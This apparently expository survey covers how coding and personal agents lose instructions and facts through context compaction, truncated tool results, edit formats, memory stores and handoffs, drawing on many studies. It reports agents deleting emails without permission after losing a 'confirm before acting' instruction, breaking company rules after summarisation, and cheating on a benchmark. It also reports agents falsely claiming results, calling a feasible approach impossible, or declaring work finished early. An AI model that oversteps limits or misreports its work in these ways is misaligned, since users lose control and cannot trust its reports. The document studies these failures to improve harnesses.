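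That is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Both weaker versions also lacked five other aids, including reminders to save, a count of the remaining actions and warnings about repeated failures. Only the comparison between one screenshot and all of them changes nothing else, and those scores differ by a single point, with one run each. Seven tasks hit the limit of 100 actions with one screenshot, against three with all of them. This is weak evidence for the idea, since an agent that keeps losing sight of its windows would spend actions finding them again.

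### One session with and without compaction

A change in an agent's approach may not show in benchmark scores, because the agent may still reach an acceptable result. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) looked for such changes directly by resuming one session many times.

In the original session, a user of Pi complained that text copied with the mouse came out with stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that it could intercept Pi's own copy function and clean the text there. It recorded this decision only in its reasoning. The harness compacted the history before the agent had written any code. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

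Woolford and Suzuki froze the session just before the compaction and resumed it with different methods. A run counted as keeping its direction if the finished code intercepted the copy function.

| Method | Runs that kept the direction |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| TC | 24 of 35 |
| TC, with the old reasoning out of reach | 40 of 70 |
| Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc | 12 of 35 |

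TC and pi-vcc shorten the history with fixed rules rather than a model-written summary, and let the agent search the older material. TC keeps everything the user and the agent wrote to each other, plus a one-line record of each tool call. pi-vcc keeps the agent's exact words only for the most recent part of the history.

With the full history, the agent never changed course. The failures after compaction are therefore harness faults under the definition used here, even when the model wrote the summary, because the later calls never received the original record. Agents with the full history sometimes had the same doubts about intercepting the copy function as agents working from a summary, but only those with the full history could see how they had already resolved them.

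Everything the agent needed was still in Pi's source code, and most agents read the relevant file again. Across the compacted runs, agents that already had the plan in mind when they reread the file kept the plan in 65 of 76 cases, compared with 38 of 86 for those that did not. Information on disk is less useful to an agent that no longer knows what to look for.

TC's search tool returned the old plan in six runs, and the agent kept to it in five of them. In the sixth, the agent searched only after it had settled on another approach, and it did not go back. When the researchers removed the text that explained what TC had deleted and how to retrieve it, no agent searched for its earlier decisions.

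Switching to a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, did not solve the problem. None of 20 runs kept the direction after Pi's default summary, compared with 14 of 20 under TC without the old reasoning. TC is the researchers' own design, but they registered their predictions in advance and used scorers who did not know which method had produced each result. The larger weakness is that all the results come from one session, chosen because compaction had already gone wrong in it, so they show that compaction can cause this failure but not how often it does.

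### Losing a standing instruction

An instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything" is easy to lose, because the agent can continue the task without it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted on X that she had told OpenClaw, her open-source personal assistant, to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox.

A single incident cannot show what compaction contributed, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a controlled version of one in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it with Pi's prompt and sent a neutral message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

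The summary had left out the instruction in 28 of those 30 sessions. Overall, 75 summaries left it out, so the agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions that lost the instruction, compared with 8% of those that kept it. Unauthorised deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13 when the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, which suggests that roughly half the failures were harness faults. In the remaining 13, the agent had the instruction in its context and ignored it, though gpt-oss-120b is weak by current standards.

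The same researchers also tested many other instructions by inserting an instruction into a long history, compacting the history, and then asking a model a question with two possible answers, only one of which respected the instruction. The summaries and other compacted histories kept just 17% of the instructions on average. The rate depended heavily on the material. GPT-5.4-mini kept up to 98% in one setting and as few as 6.7% in another, and retention in one set of agent histories was about 90% when the history was only 10,000 tokens long.

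Real users probably lose fewer instructions than this. Many of the test histories were separate conversations joined together, so a summariser had little evidence that an early remark still applied. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real Claude Code sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of what users had asked for. Most of the lost instructions were about conduct. Summaries dropped 6% of feature requests, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone.

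In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether losing a rule changes what agents do, using seven models and nine rules. One rule forbade email to anyone outside the company, and the agent was later told to send some. No model broke a rule that was in its context. After the harness had summarised the history, the models broke the rules in 30% of trials. With no rule at all, they took the forbidden actions in 47%.

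Chen also found that GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, but never when the rule was put back into the same summary. The model also obeyed the rule throughout a long uncompacted history, so length alone was not the cause.

In another test, one model wrote the summary and a different model acted on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, with 15 trials in each cell.

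| Summariser | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Both the summariser and the acting model affect how often violations occur, although Chen attributes the failure only to the summariser. The summariser clearly matters more, since GLM's summaries kept violations low for every acting model. But given the same DeepSeek summaries, the acting models had violation rates ranging from 33 to 93%.

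The headline rate also reflects a harsh test, because Chen gave the summariser a tight word limit. Cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%. The rules that models broke were mostly arbitrary company rules. Models usually still refused requests they had been trained to refuse, such as revealing a customer's social security number.

In Chen's comparison, truncation led to violations in 38% of trials and summarising led to them in 26%. A method that always kept the oldest turn led to none, because the rule was in that turn. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which the harness never compacts. Copying the user's rules into a protected part of the context after each compaction worked equally well in the ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect users' instructions in a separate list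 as they arrived, which kept over 90% of them.

Without such protection, losses compound with each compaction. If a fact has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, independently of the others, it has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving five (Illustration 2).

In practice, losses from repeated compactions are not independent. Salle and colleagues counted how many of three rules against cheating survived on ProgramBench, where agents must rebuild an existing program without copying it. The first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules on average, so about 69% survived. At that rate, ten independent compactions would leave less than a tenth of one rule, but about one of the three remained after ten. Part of the reason is that models differ: a summary by Opus 4.6 was missing 0.51 rules on average and one by GPT-5.3-Codex was missing 2.73, although the prompt explicitly called for constraints.

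The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not start it. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include that rule in the summary.

### Recording a false result

A summary can also add a false claim. A July 2026 paper by H. Tamba describes a script that printed partial results before the system killed it. According to *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, a blog article about the paper, the summary recorded two rounds of the work as successfully completed. The output file contained eleven error messages and no successful entries. A later session, running on a different Claude model, received the claim with no warning that it was unverified.

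The summariser took the results from lines that had appeared on the screen, but it left out that the process died before saving them. Tamba documents four such cases from 48 hours of work and does not estimate how common they are. A harness could guard against this one by labelling the partial output with the exit code, which shows that the process was killed.

Small changes in wording can do similar damage. In a case from *Slipstream* (2026), an agent had finished removing a function from one file and was supposed to leave a second file untouched. The summary changed the task to removing the function "from everywhere", so the agent also removed it from the second file, and the tests failed.

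*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in a summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any tool result and three contradicted a tool result. These numbers come only from failed runs, and successful runs may also contain plenty of unsupported entries, so they don't establish that false summaries are a major cause of failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a task can fail after compaction for unrelated reasons. Only a restoration test could show which entries caused a failure.

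In the copying experiment, 26 of Qwen3.8-27B's 35 default summaries stated flatly that an extension could not change how Pi copies text. Yet Woolford and Suzuki found no clear link between a summary's claims and whether the agent kept its direction, and several agents soon overturned strongly negative summaries. GPT-6.1 Terra's summaries all presented the work as a finished investigation, and none of its agents recovered.

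Hermes Agent, another open-source harness, tries to limit the damage by labelling every summary as background reference, but a label may not be enough. Most of the Qwen agents knew they were working from a summary, and 12 of the 35 checked one of its claims, but usually a minor one about trailing spaces that was quick to test. They tended to accept the summary's verdict on the copy function, and one described it as something "I confirmed earlier".

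## Tool outputs and edit formats that lose information

Some information never reaches the history. An agent can read and edit files only through tools. Each tool has a wrapper, the part of the harness that turns the model's request into an action and the outcome into text. A faulty wrapper can make an agent seem to have forgotten something when it never saw the information or couldn't complete the action.

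### One tool call, stage by stage

In the timeout example, suppose the agent decides to put the timeout back to 5 seconds. The edit goes through five stages:

1. The harness describes the available tools to the model, including the arguments each one takes.
2. The model writes a request. Here it names the edit tool and gives the file, the old line and the new line.
3. The wrapper parses the request, picking out the tool's name and the arguments.
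4. The wrapper carries out the action.
5. The wrapper turns the outcome into text, often shortens it, and adds it to the context.

*TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) points out that tool descriptions take up space on every call. Fifty tools with 400-token descriptions would occupy 20,000 tokens. In the earlier truncation example, which had 90,000 tokens free and used 3,000 per step, adding these descriptions would make the harness delete the first observation at step 24 instead of step 31. They would matter much less in a million-token window.

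A harness can lose text that the model or the user wrote. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 255 bugs that depend on both the model's output and how the harness handles it. In one, a model using Google's Gemini CLI wrote a description of its changes with some words between backticks. The harness passed the text to the command line, which treats anything between backticks as a command, and those words vanished. In another, the model returned an empty response, and Gemini CLI silently dropped the user's latest message and carried on, so the agent would seem to have ignored the user.

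The wrapper may hide a failure at the execution stage. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) describes a database tool that did not report errors from a deletion. If an edit tool hides a failed edit in the same way, the context records a change that never happened. The agent may build on the missing change, or it may find the old code later and repeat the edit, which looks like a Step Loop. Checking the log of tool calls for the edit request distinguishes this fault from an agent announcing an edit it never requested.

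### Results that arrive incomplete

Suppose a tool returns only the first 500 lines of a test file, with no notice that the output was cut off. If two tests in that file use the same temporary file and the second starts at line 700, the agent will report that only one test uses it. To a colleague, the agent will seem to have forgotten the rest of the test file.

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this kind of loss in an agent that diagnoses faults from recordings of a Linux system's activity. Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third. Yet the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window, so a nearly empty window does not mean the model received everything.

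The wrapper kept only the first 6,000 characters of each result. The results were in JSON, a text format made up of named fields, and the fields always came in the same order, so the cut always removed the last ones. When a result was cut, the list of processes that had started during the recording reached the model in 99.3% of calls, but the list of processes already running reached it in only 4.7%. The agent correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 out of 60 faults involving newly started processes, but only 0 to 24 out of 60 involving processes already running.

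The researchers had put this gap down to the limits of the recordings. To find out whether the cut was responsible, they ran the same agent on smaller recordings with and without it:

| Version | Correct diagnoses | Median tool calls | Median computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired harness | 14 of 15 | 53 | 18 |
| Results cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 32 |
| Results cut, fields in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 36 |

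Sehgal and colleagues had predicted that reversing the fields would lower accuracy, because the cut would then remove the list that included the culprit. But the culprit was the busiest process in the recording, so it also appeared near the top of other tables. The agent had to do more work because of the cut, but it found the culprit in those tables and still answered correctly.

A culprit that appears in only one list should be harder to recover. On a larger recording with a less conspicuous culprit, the agent succeeded in three of six runs with the repaired harness and in none of five with the cut. That fits the explanation, but the runs are too few to show that the cut caused the original gap.

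Truncation seems to be rarer in ordinary coding. Kumar found truncation notices in 518 of 56,164 tool results from 600 published runs, or under 1%. The typical result was 118 to 286 tokens long, depending on the model and harness. But the truncation count omits cuts that left no notice, and the collection excluded runs that reached their step limit, where an agent might have spent its time rereading a long log.

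Other harnesses save long results to a file and give the model an index or a preview. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 158 questions that agents had to answer with a chemistry simulator. When the tool returned only a table of contents for the simulator's report, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42 to 60% of runs, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

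The GPT models often had the simulator write a second file, which listed the same values with more digits, and answered from that file. In one case the report listed a pH of 2.751 and the second file listed 2.75065. GPT-5.1 truncated 2.75065 to 2.750 and chose the wrong answer.

To isolate the effect of delivery, the researchers froze GPT-5.2's runs just after a simulation and continued each one twice, once with the report in the model's context and once with the index. GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% of questions correctly with the report and 61.8% with the index. Since delivering the report prevented these failures, they count as harness faults. But in many of these cases the model also had a correct value and rounded it wrongly, so the harness was not the only weakness. Telling GPT-5.2 to round correctly did not help, but telling it to answer from the report restored its usual accuracy. GPT-5.4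 also skipped the report, but its overall accuracy did not clearly fall.

Information can also go missing before it reaches the harness. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) tested 15 scientific databases and related tools and confirmed 91 failures in which a call appeared to succeed but returned an incomplete or misleading result. They traced 52 to the services' own interfaces and 25 to the wrappers. The agent usually told the user about an obvious failure, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that results might be truncated. The researchers tested only for faults they already had reason to suspect, so the count does not show how common such failures are.

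### Files that change after the agent reads them

When an agent reads a file, the tool result contains the file as it was at that moment. If the user edits the file afterwards, the old version stays in the context, and the agent may write code that undoes the user's work.

Chen and colleagues report that a Codex user described this kind of overwriting and suggested that the harness check the file's version before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". That would be right if the model overwrote changes that were in its context. If its context held only the old copy, the model could not have detected the changes without rereading the file.

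The agent's own edits also make earlier copies of a file in the context out of date, so many edit tools return the changed part of the file. In the runs Kumar studied, these results averaged 787 tokens, compared with 294 for reading files and running commands. A harness that clears old tool results therefore saves more space, on average, by clearing an edit result, but it may remove the only up-to-date copy of the code in the context.

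### How edit formats fail

Kumar credits SWE-agent (2024) with introducing the "agent–computer interface", a set of purpose-built tools that return short, structured results. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, reports that many agents have since adopted the same edit format. The model quotes the old text exactly and supplies the new text, and the harness makes the replacement.

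One wrong space is enough to make such an edit fail. In another Gemini CLI bug described by Chen and colleagues, the model quoted text that did not exactly match the file, and the tool reported that it had found no occurrences. The agent kept rereading the file and making the same mistake until it reached its step limit or the user gave up. The agent seems unable to remember a file it has just read, even if the model understood the code and got only the indentation wrong.

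An exact quotation can also match several places. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) reports a test in which 11 of 97 edits failed because the quoted text occurred more than once. The edits were generated automatically from known correct changes, so memory played no part. To avoid multiple matches, the repair system in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) tells the model to quote a unique passage.

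Line numbers avoid the need to quote anything, but they go out of date as soon as someone adds a line higher up. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, compared the formats using 640 edits to real Python files. He simulated changes between reading and editing by altering indentation or shifting lines:

| How the edit identifies its target | Correct | Wrong place, no error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
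| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, which quotes the surrounding lines | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers, after a shift of one line | 0% | 99.1% |

Almost all the remaining edits failed with an error, so an agent would at least know to try again. The edits were made without a model, so the figures show how well each format works on a changed file, not how often models make mistakes with it.

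Approximate matching looks best in the table, but it became much riskier when one edit changed several places, putting 39.3% of those edits in the wrong place without reporting an error. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that tries nine kinds of match in turn, some of them very loose. Each extra attempt may apply a good edit that would otherwise have failed, or it may change the wrong code.

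### An experiment that changed only the edit format

In February 2026, the programmer Can Bölük compared three edit formats in his own harness. He argued in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026) that people often blame models for failures of the edit tool. The title mentions 15 models, but the text says 16.

The first was Codex's patch format, and the second was exact replacement, as in Claude Code. The third, hashline, was Bölük's own. With hashline, when the model reads a file, each line comes with its number and a short code calculated from its contents. The model refers to these labels in its edits instead of quoting the old text. If a line has changed since the model read it, the code will usually no longer match, and the harness rejects the edit.

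For each of 180 tasks, Bölük took a file from React, a widely used JavaScript project, and introduced a small bug, such as a deleted check. He described the bug in plain English, gave each model three attempts, each in a fresh session, and compared each result with the original file.

The patch format did worst for nearly every model, and hashline matched or beat exact replacement for most. Grok Code Fast 1 improved most, from 6.7% with patches to 68.3% with hashline. Grok 4 Fast produced 61% less output because it no longer kept retrying failed edits. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% with hashline, five points above the best alternative.

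The largest gains mostly reflect the difficulty of using an unfamiliar format. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that OpenAI trains its models to edit with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to edit by replacing text. Cursor gives each model the format it knows because an unfamiliar format leads to more mistakes and extra reasoning. Grok 4 failed to produce a usable patch about half the time in Bölük's benchmark, but this is weak evidence of how well it remembered the code.

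The evidence that hashline is better than exact replacement is weaker. Bölük tested his own invention on small, artificial bugs from one project, and a valid fix that differed from the original code could count as a failure. *Hashline vs Replace*, by nwyin, compared the two formats using three models on 20 tasks in each of three programming languages. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and language, exact replacement scored 79% and hashline 76%. With only one attempt per task in each combination, this difference is too small to favour either format, but the result casts doubt on a general advantage for hashline.

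nwyin also looked at 20 failed replacements. Only one had a spacing error. About eight included line numbers in the quoted text, and about eleven quoted text that the model had made up. The invented text may reflect a real model limit, provided the file was in the context. The line numbers are harder to assign. nwyin calls them a model bug, but the model may have copied them from the way the harness displayed the file. In this small sample, at least, one wrong space was rarely the problem.

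### What bug reports show

Shah and colleagues analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. Most produced visible errors. The most common symptoms were invalid data (80 cases), failures during execution (68) and unhandled exceptions (45). Only 24 faults, or 6.8% of those in the table of symptoms, showed up as odd agent behaviour, such as repeating steps or losing track of the conversation. The researchers linked half of these to how the software tracked the agent's state.

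The 6.8% probably underestimates how often harness faults look like forgetting. The sample came from closed reports and completed code changes, so it would miss faults that users blamed on the model and never reported. This selection may also overstate how often the harness is the cause, because developers of these projects can fix their own code but not the model.

*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a larger survey, covering 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. It attributes 137 of them (3.5%) to mistakes in tracking the state of files, 38 to compaction and 13 to spaces or tabs. In a separate classification by symptom, 121 bugs involved edits that failed or changed the wrong file, and 45 involved actions that the agent reported but had not performed. The survey attributes only 10% of all the bugs to the model's behaviour, but it generally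 did not count a model's occasional errors as bugs, so this figure does not show what share of failures models cause.

Chen and colleagues studied 255 bugs. The most common symptom, found in 108 of them, was a wrong result with no warning. Another 33 were retry loops. The same model mistake could produce different symptoms depending on the harness. When a model gave a tool unexpected arguments, LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model for another try, and 13 of its 29 cases became loops.

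Users and developers often disagreed about where to fix these bugs. Users blamed the harness or proposed changing it in 168 cases. Developers accepted a change to the harness in 62 and explicitly blamed the model in 39, but took no clear position in most of the others.

Many harness bugs also go unreported. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) describes a program that automatically writes tests for harnesses. It found 122 bugs in the latest releases of several agents. Of those bugs, 88 were new, and developers have confirmed 69 of the new ones.

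### Wrappers that make the loss visible

The simplest remedy for truncation is to tell the agent that something is missing and how to get it. In the runs Kumar examined, the agent's next action was a narrower request 76.9% of the time after the 468 notices that included advice, such as searching for a narrower term, compared with 44.0% after the 50 notices without advice. The advice probably helped, but the notices weren't assigned at random, and the runs don't show whether the agents found what they needed.

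A wrapper can also cut more selectively. Sehgal and colleagues replaced their fixed cut with one that removes whole rows and keeps some of every list. On 864 recorded results, the old method broke every result over the limit and the new one broke none. They also examined seven agent frameworks and found two tools that still cut by position. One keeps the first 500 characters, and the other deletes the middle of any result over 20,000 characters.

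An edit tool can do the equivalent by refusing an edit when its target is uncertain. Althoubi built a tool that rejects short or ambiguous matches, and in 8,320 trials it put an edit in the wrong place without reporting an error once. It also refuses some edits that would have been correct. He tried the same approach on shell commands. A check for bad syntax and missing programs caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Adding a check of each command's options raised this to 95.8%, but also flagged 10% of valid commands.

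Explicit errors help developers as well as agents. Cursor treats every unexplained tool error as a bug in its harness and alerts its engineers when the rate rises. Heule and Katz report that this work cut unexpected errors about tenfold, though they don't say how much it improved the agent's results. They also warn that errors remain in the context and can worsen the model's later decisions. In the Gemini CLI loop, the agent received an accurate message that the quoted text was not in the file, but the message didn't identify which character was wrong.

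## Notes and memory carried between sessions and agents

A job may take several sessions, each with its own history, or a lead agent may divide it among helpers. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that every Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window. If the agent in the timeout example stops for the night, the next morning's session has no record of step 12 in its context, even though the harness never truncated or summarised anything. The new agent can read the code, but it won't know that the longer timeout failed unless somebody wrote that down. A helper that receives only a brief similarly lacks any history the brief leaves out.

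Harnesses carry information across these gaps in three main ways. A progress file is an ordinary file that one session updates and the next one reads. A memory store holds many separate notes, and the harness or the model searches it for relevant ones. A handoff is a message between agents, such as a brief, a helper's report or a note to a successor.

### Four points of loss

A fact can go missing at four points in each design. In the timeout example, the losses might look like this:

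| Loss | Progress file | Memory store | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never written | The log lists edits but not the failed experiment | The model that extracts notes skips the result | The brief says "fix the test" and omits the earlier attempt |
| Written wrongly | The log says the longer timeout helped | A note names the wrong test | The helper reports a guess as a finding |
| Not retrieved | The next session never opens the log | A search for "unreliable test" misses a note about timeouts | The lead agent doesn't open the file with the helper's results |
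| Out of date | The log says two tests share a file, but a colleague has since separated them | The search returns an old setting | Someone changes the code after the lead agent writes the brief |

The model often chooses what to write, so it helps to judge the writing and the reading separately. If the evening session had the timeout result in its context and an instruction to record its findings, but still left the result out, the omission is a model limit. If the morning session then repeats the experiment, that is still a harness fault, provided the original record would have prevented the repetition.

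Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a typical arrangement in which Claude asks to create, view or change a file and the developer's application carries out the request. Anthropic's API adds an instruction to check the memory directory first, record progress and assume that the context could disappear at any moment. If the application fails to save a file, or opens the wrong directory in the next session, Claude can't prevent the loss. The text may also be cut off after 16,000 characters when Claude views a file, and Claude then has to ask for the rest.

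Like a model summarising a history, a model writing notes must decide, in Anthropic's words, "what's worth remembering before it knows what's next".

### Progress files

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes two ways Claude Opus 4.5 failed when asked to build a large web application from a one-line request over many context windows, even with compaction available. It often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. The next session then had to guess what had happened from unfinished, undocumented code, and spent a long time getting the basic application to work again. Later in a project, a new session would see that several features worked and declare the whole job done.

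Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a separate prompt, which told it to create four things for its successors:

- a setup script called `init.sh`
- a log of completed work called `claude-progress.txt`
- an initial commit in Git, the version-control system, so that later sessions could see what had changed
- a list of required features, more than 200 for a copy of the claude.ai website, with every feature initially marked as failing

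Each later session worked on a small piece, left the code in a usable state and updated the records. The team kept the feature list in JSON because the models were less likely to overwrite it, according to a conference's page about a talk on this design (AI Engineer, 2026).

The log and Git history address the undocumented, half-finished feature, where the next agent lacked information that the previous one had. The premature finish is harder to classify. The agent hadn't lost a complete list of features, because none had existed, and a more careful model could have compared the application with the original request. Anthropic's account describes what its engineers observed, so it doesn't establish how much each file helped.

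A progress file also passes on mistakes, so Anthropic's memory documentation recommends marking a feature complete only after testing it end to end, not when the agent has written the code.

In later work, Anthropic had a coding agent and a testing agent communicate through files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, so Anthropic's earlier harness cleared the context and started a new agent from a structured handoff. Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, and Anthropic removed the resets. Each reset risked losing information, and that risk was worth taking only while the resets compensated for a weakness in the model.

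A harness can keep other records besides notes. The hosted service in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* stores every event in a log outside the model's context, and the harness can fetch any part of that log later. The agent or the harness can then recover a fact missing from the notes, provided that something prompts it to look.

### Searching a large memory

*Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a file-based memory in Minecraft. The harness saves the images, actions and outcomes from the whole run and builds a searchable index of them. The model adds its own notes, plans and reusable procedures, with references to the original records. The agent had to mine a diamond in one task, which had 10 milestones, and work towards defeating the Ender Dragon in the other, which had 24.

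The table shows the average number of milestones over three runs.

| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol, diamond | GPT-5.6 Sol, dragon | GPT-6 Astra, diamond | GPT-6 Astra, dragon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 9.7 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| No stored images | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Plain chronological log instead of the index | 8.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| No persistent memory | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

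Su and colleagues also removed the procedures the agent had written, which lowered Sol's scores to 8.7 and 9.0. Without consolidation, the step that turns records into general notes and procedures, Astra scored 9.0 on both tasks.

With three runs each, differences of about one milestone mean little, but Astra's drop from 16 milestones to between 9 and 10 on the dragon task is much larger. Full memory added 9.7 milestones on that task, and removing the images, the index or the consolidation step reduced the total by more than six in each case. Those three losses add up to about twice the total gain, so the parts must depend on one another, and the experiment can't separate their individual contributions.

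Replacing the index left the agent with a log to search, so the lower scores suggest a retrieval problem. The stored images let the agent catch errors in its notes. In one run, it recorded a sheep on a hillside and planned to return for food, but when it enlarged the original image, it saw that the animal was a wolf and corrected the note. If the harness had kept only the text, the agent could not have checked.

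A further experiment isolated the effect of the memory's contents. New agents had to find ore in a world that an earlier agent had explored. They succeeded in 1 of 12 trials without the earlier agent's memory and in 11 of 12 with all of it. Copies of the memory from before the earlier agent found the ore gave no benefit, because that agent had not yet discovered the location, not because it had forgotten it.

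### Facts that change after the agent stores them

A note that was accurate when the agent wrote it can become harmful later. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated this with a stream of 160 tasks, each requiring a choice of tool. The memory recorded which tool had worked for each kind of task and supplied that record when the same kind recurred. Partway through, the environment changed which tool it accepted, without notice. An append-only memory kept every old record available for retrieval.

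Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulation 50 times, then did the same with a version that ran real tools on real files. These are the success rates after the change:

| Memory | Simulation | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| None | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Cleared after failures | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| Contradicted records withdrawn | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Simple programs, rather than a language model, chose the tools in these tests, so that random variation in a model's output wouldn't obscure the effect of the memory. A language model might notice that the old tool kept failing and try another, so 0.21 is not an estimate of how a real agent would do. The figure also covers only the period after the change, and append-only memory did well while its records were still correct.

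The paper gives a condition for memory to be worse than none:

ξη > b

Here ξ is the probability that the memory supplies an outdated value, η is the probability that the agent follows it, and b is the benefit from records that are still correct. If the agent receives an outdated value in half its tasks and follows it 80% of the time, the correct records must raise its success rate by more than 40 percentage points for the memory to help overall. A better model can lower η, and a better harness can lower ξ.

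Overwriting old records did not solve the problem in the simulation. One version that replaced a record only when a different tool succeeded also scored 0.210, because the program had no new success to store as long as it followed the old record. Replacement worked much better when the new facts arrived as plain statements. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions about updated facts with 58% accuracy using append-only memory and 89% using replacement.

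Overwriting can also destroy useful history. *AMBER* (2026) examined web agents that had tried an invalid action and received an error message. Agents that kept rewriting their memory still had the message after two steps in only 26% of runs, and after five steps in under 1%. They repeated the rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that only added to their memory. A harness should therefore keep a list of failed attempts but overwrite an address or setting when it changes. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) also recommends overwriting facts that people revise. When its agents retrieved old and new values together without dates, they averaged them, asked the user or picked the old one.

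Choosing an old value over a new one is a model limit if the context contains both and shows which is newer. If the harness has removed the dates, the model lacks information it needs. The size of the problem also depends on the model. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), obsolete facts changed 41 of 74 correct answers to outdated ones for Qwen2.5, but 9 of 74 for the newer Qwen3.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) attributes most such errors to the memory, because using a stronger model to answer the questions barely helped with Mem0 or with a keyword search. But the stronger model also barely helped when it worked from the long conversation itself, so lost information is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

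Memory products can fail in less obvious ways. *StaleBench* (2026) reports that Mem0 dropped its check for superseded facts between releases. Developers comparing runs therefore need to know the exact version of the memory software. *StaleBench* also reports that Graphiti records which facts are outdated but doesn't use those records during retrieval. In another case, a new note used a short form of a name, and the search for related notes missed the older entry under the full name, so the model managing the store never saw the entry it should have corrected.

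*When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that many memory systems update their records only when a new message arrives. If a colleague separates the two tests' files overnight, the store receives no message and keeps its outdated note. The agent could check the code before relying on the note, but models often skip such checks. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), models that could inspect only a few sources frequently relied on an outdated restriction instead of checking where it came from.

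### Briefs, reports and takeovers

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) had models build AI agents for simulated businesses. In its harness, a lead agent interviewed the customer and explored the data, and then a coding helper worked only from the lead agent's written instructions. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the input and output fields were lost in the handoff.

The harness made this loss possible by giving the helper nothing else, but the strongest models avoided the loss in the same harness. Dividing the work didn't necessarily lower the final score either. Without an extra optimisation stage, Claude Opus 5 scored 55.7% in this harness and 51.7% in Claude Code.

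Splitting work among several helper agents adds the risk of sending information to the wrong one. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested 27 models on writing the helpers' instructions. For two closely related instructions in two team designs, the models left out a needed instruction in 8 to 17% of cases and gave an instruction to a helper that should not have had it in up to 27%.

Helpers' reports to the lead agent also lose information. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a digest of Anthropic's advice, a helper may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The summary keeps the lead agent's context cleaner, but it may omit the ideas the helper rejected.

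Information that survives a handoff may still be stated less firmly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* that handoffs often turned a firm requirement into a caveat. Restoring the full description raised the next agent's recognition of the requirement from 6.2% to 99.2%.

To measure what a successor loses, KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A second agent then continued from the same code. When both agents ran on Qwen3.6-27B, the results were:

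| What the successor received | Tasks solved | Median actions and tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 46.4% | 99 |
| Code and the full log | 52.5% | 41 |
| Code and free-form notes | 51.4% | 53 |
| Code and structured notes | 50.8% | 55 |

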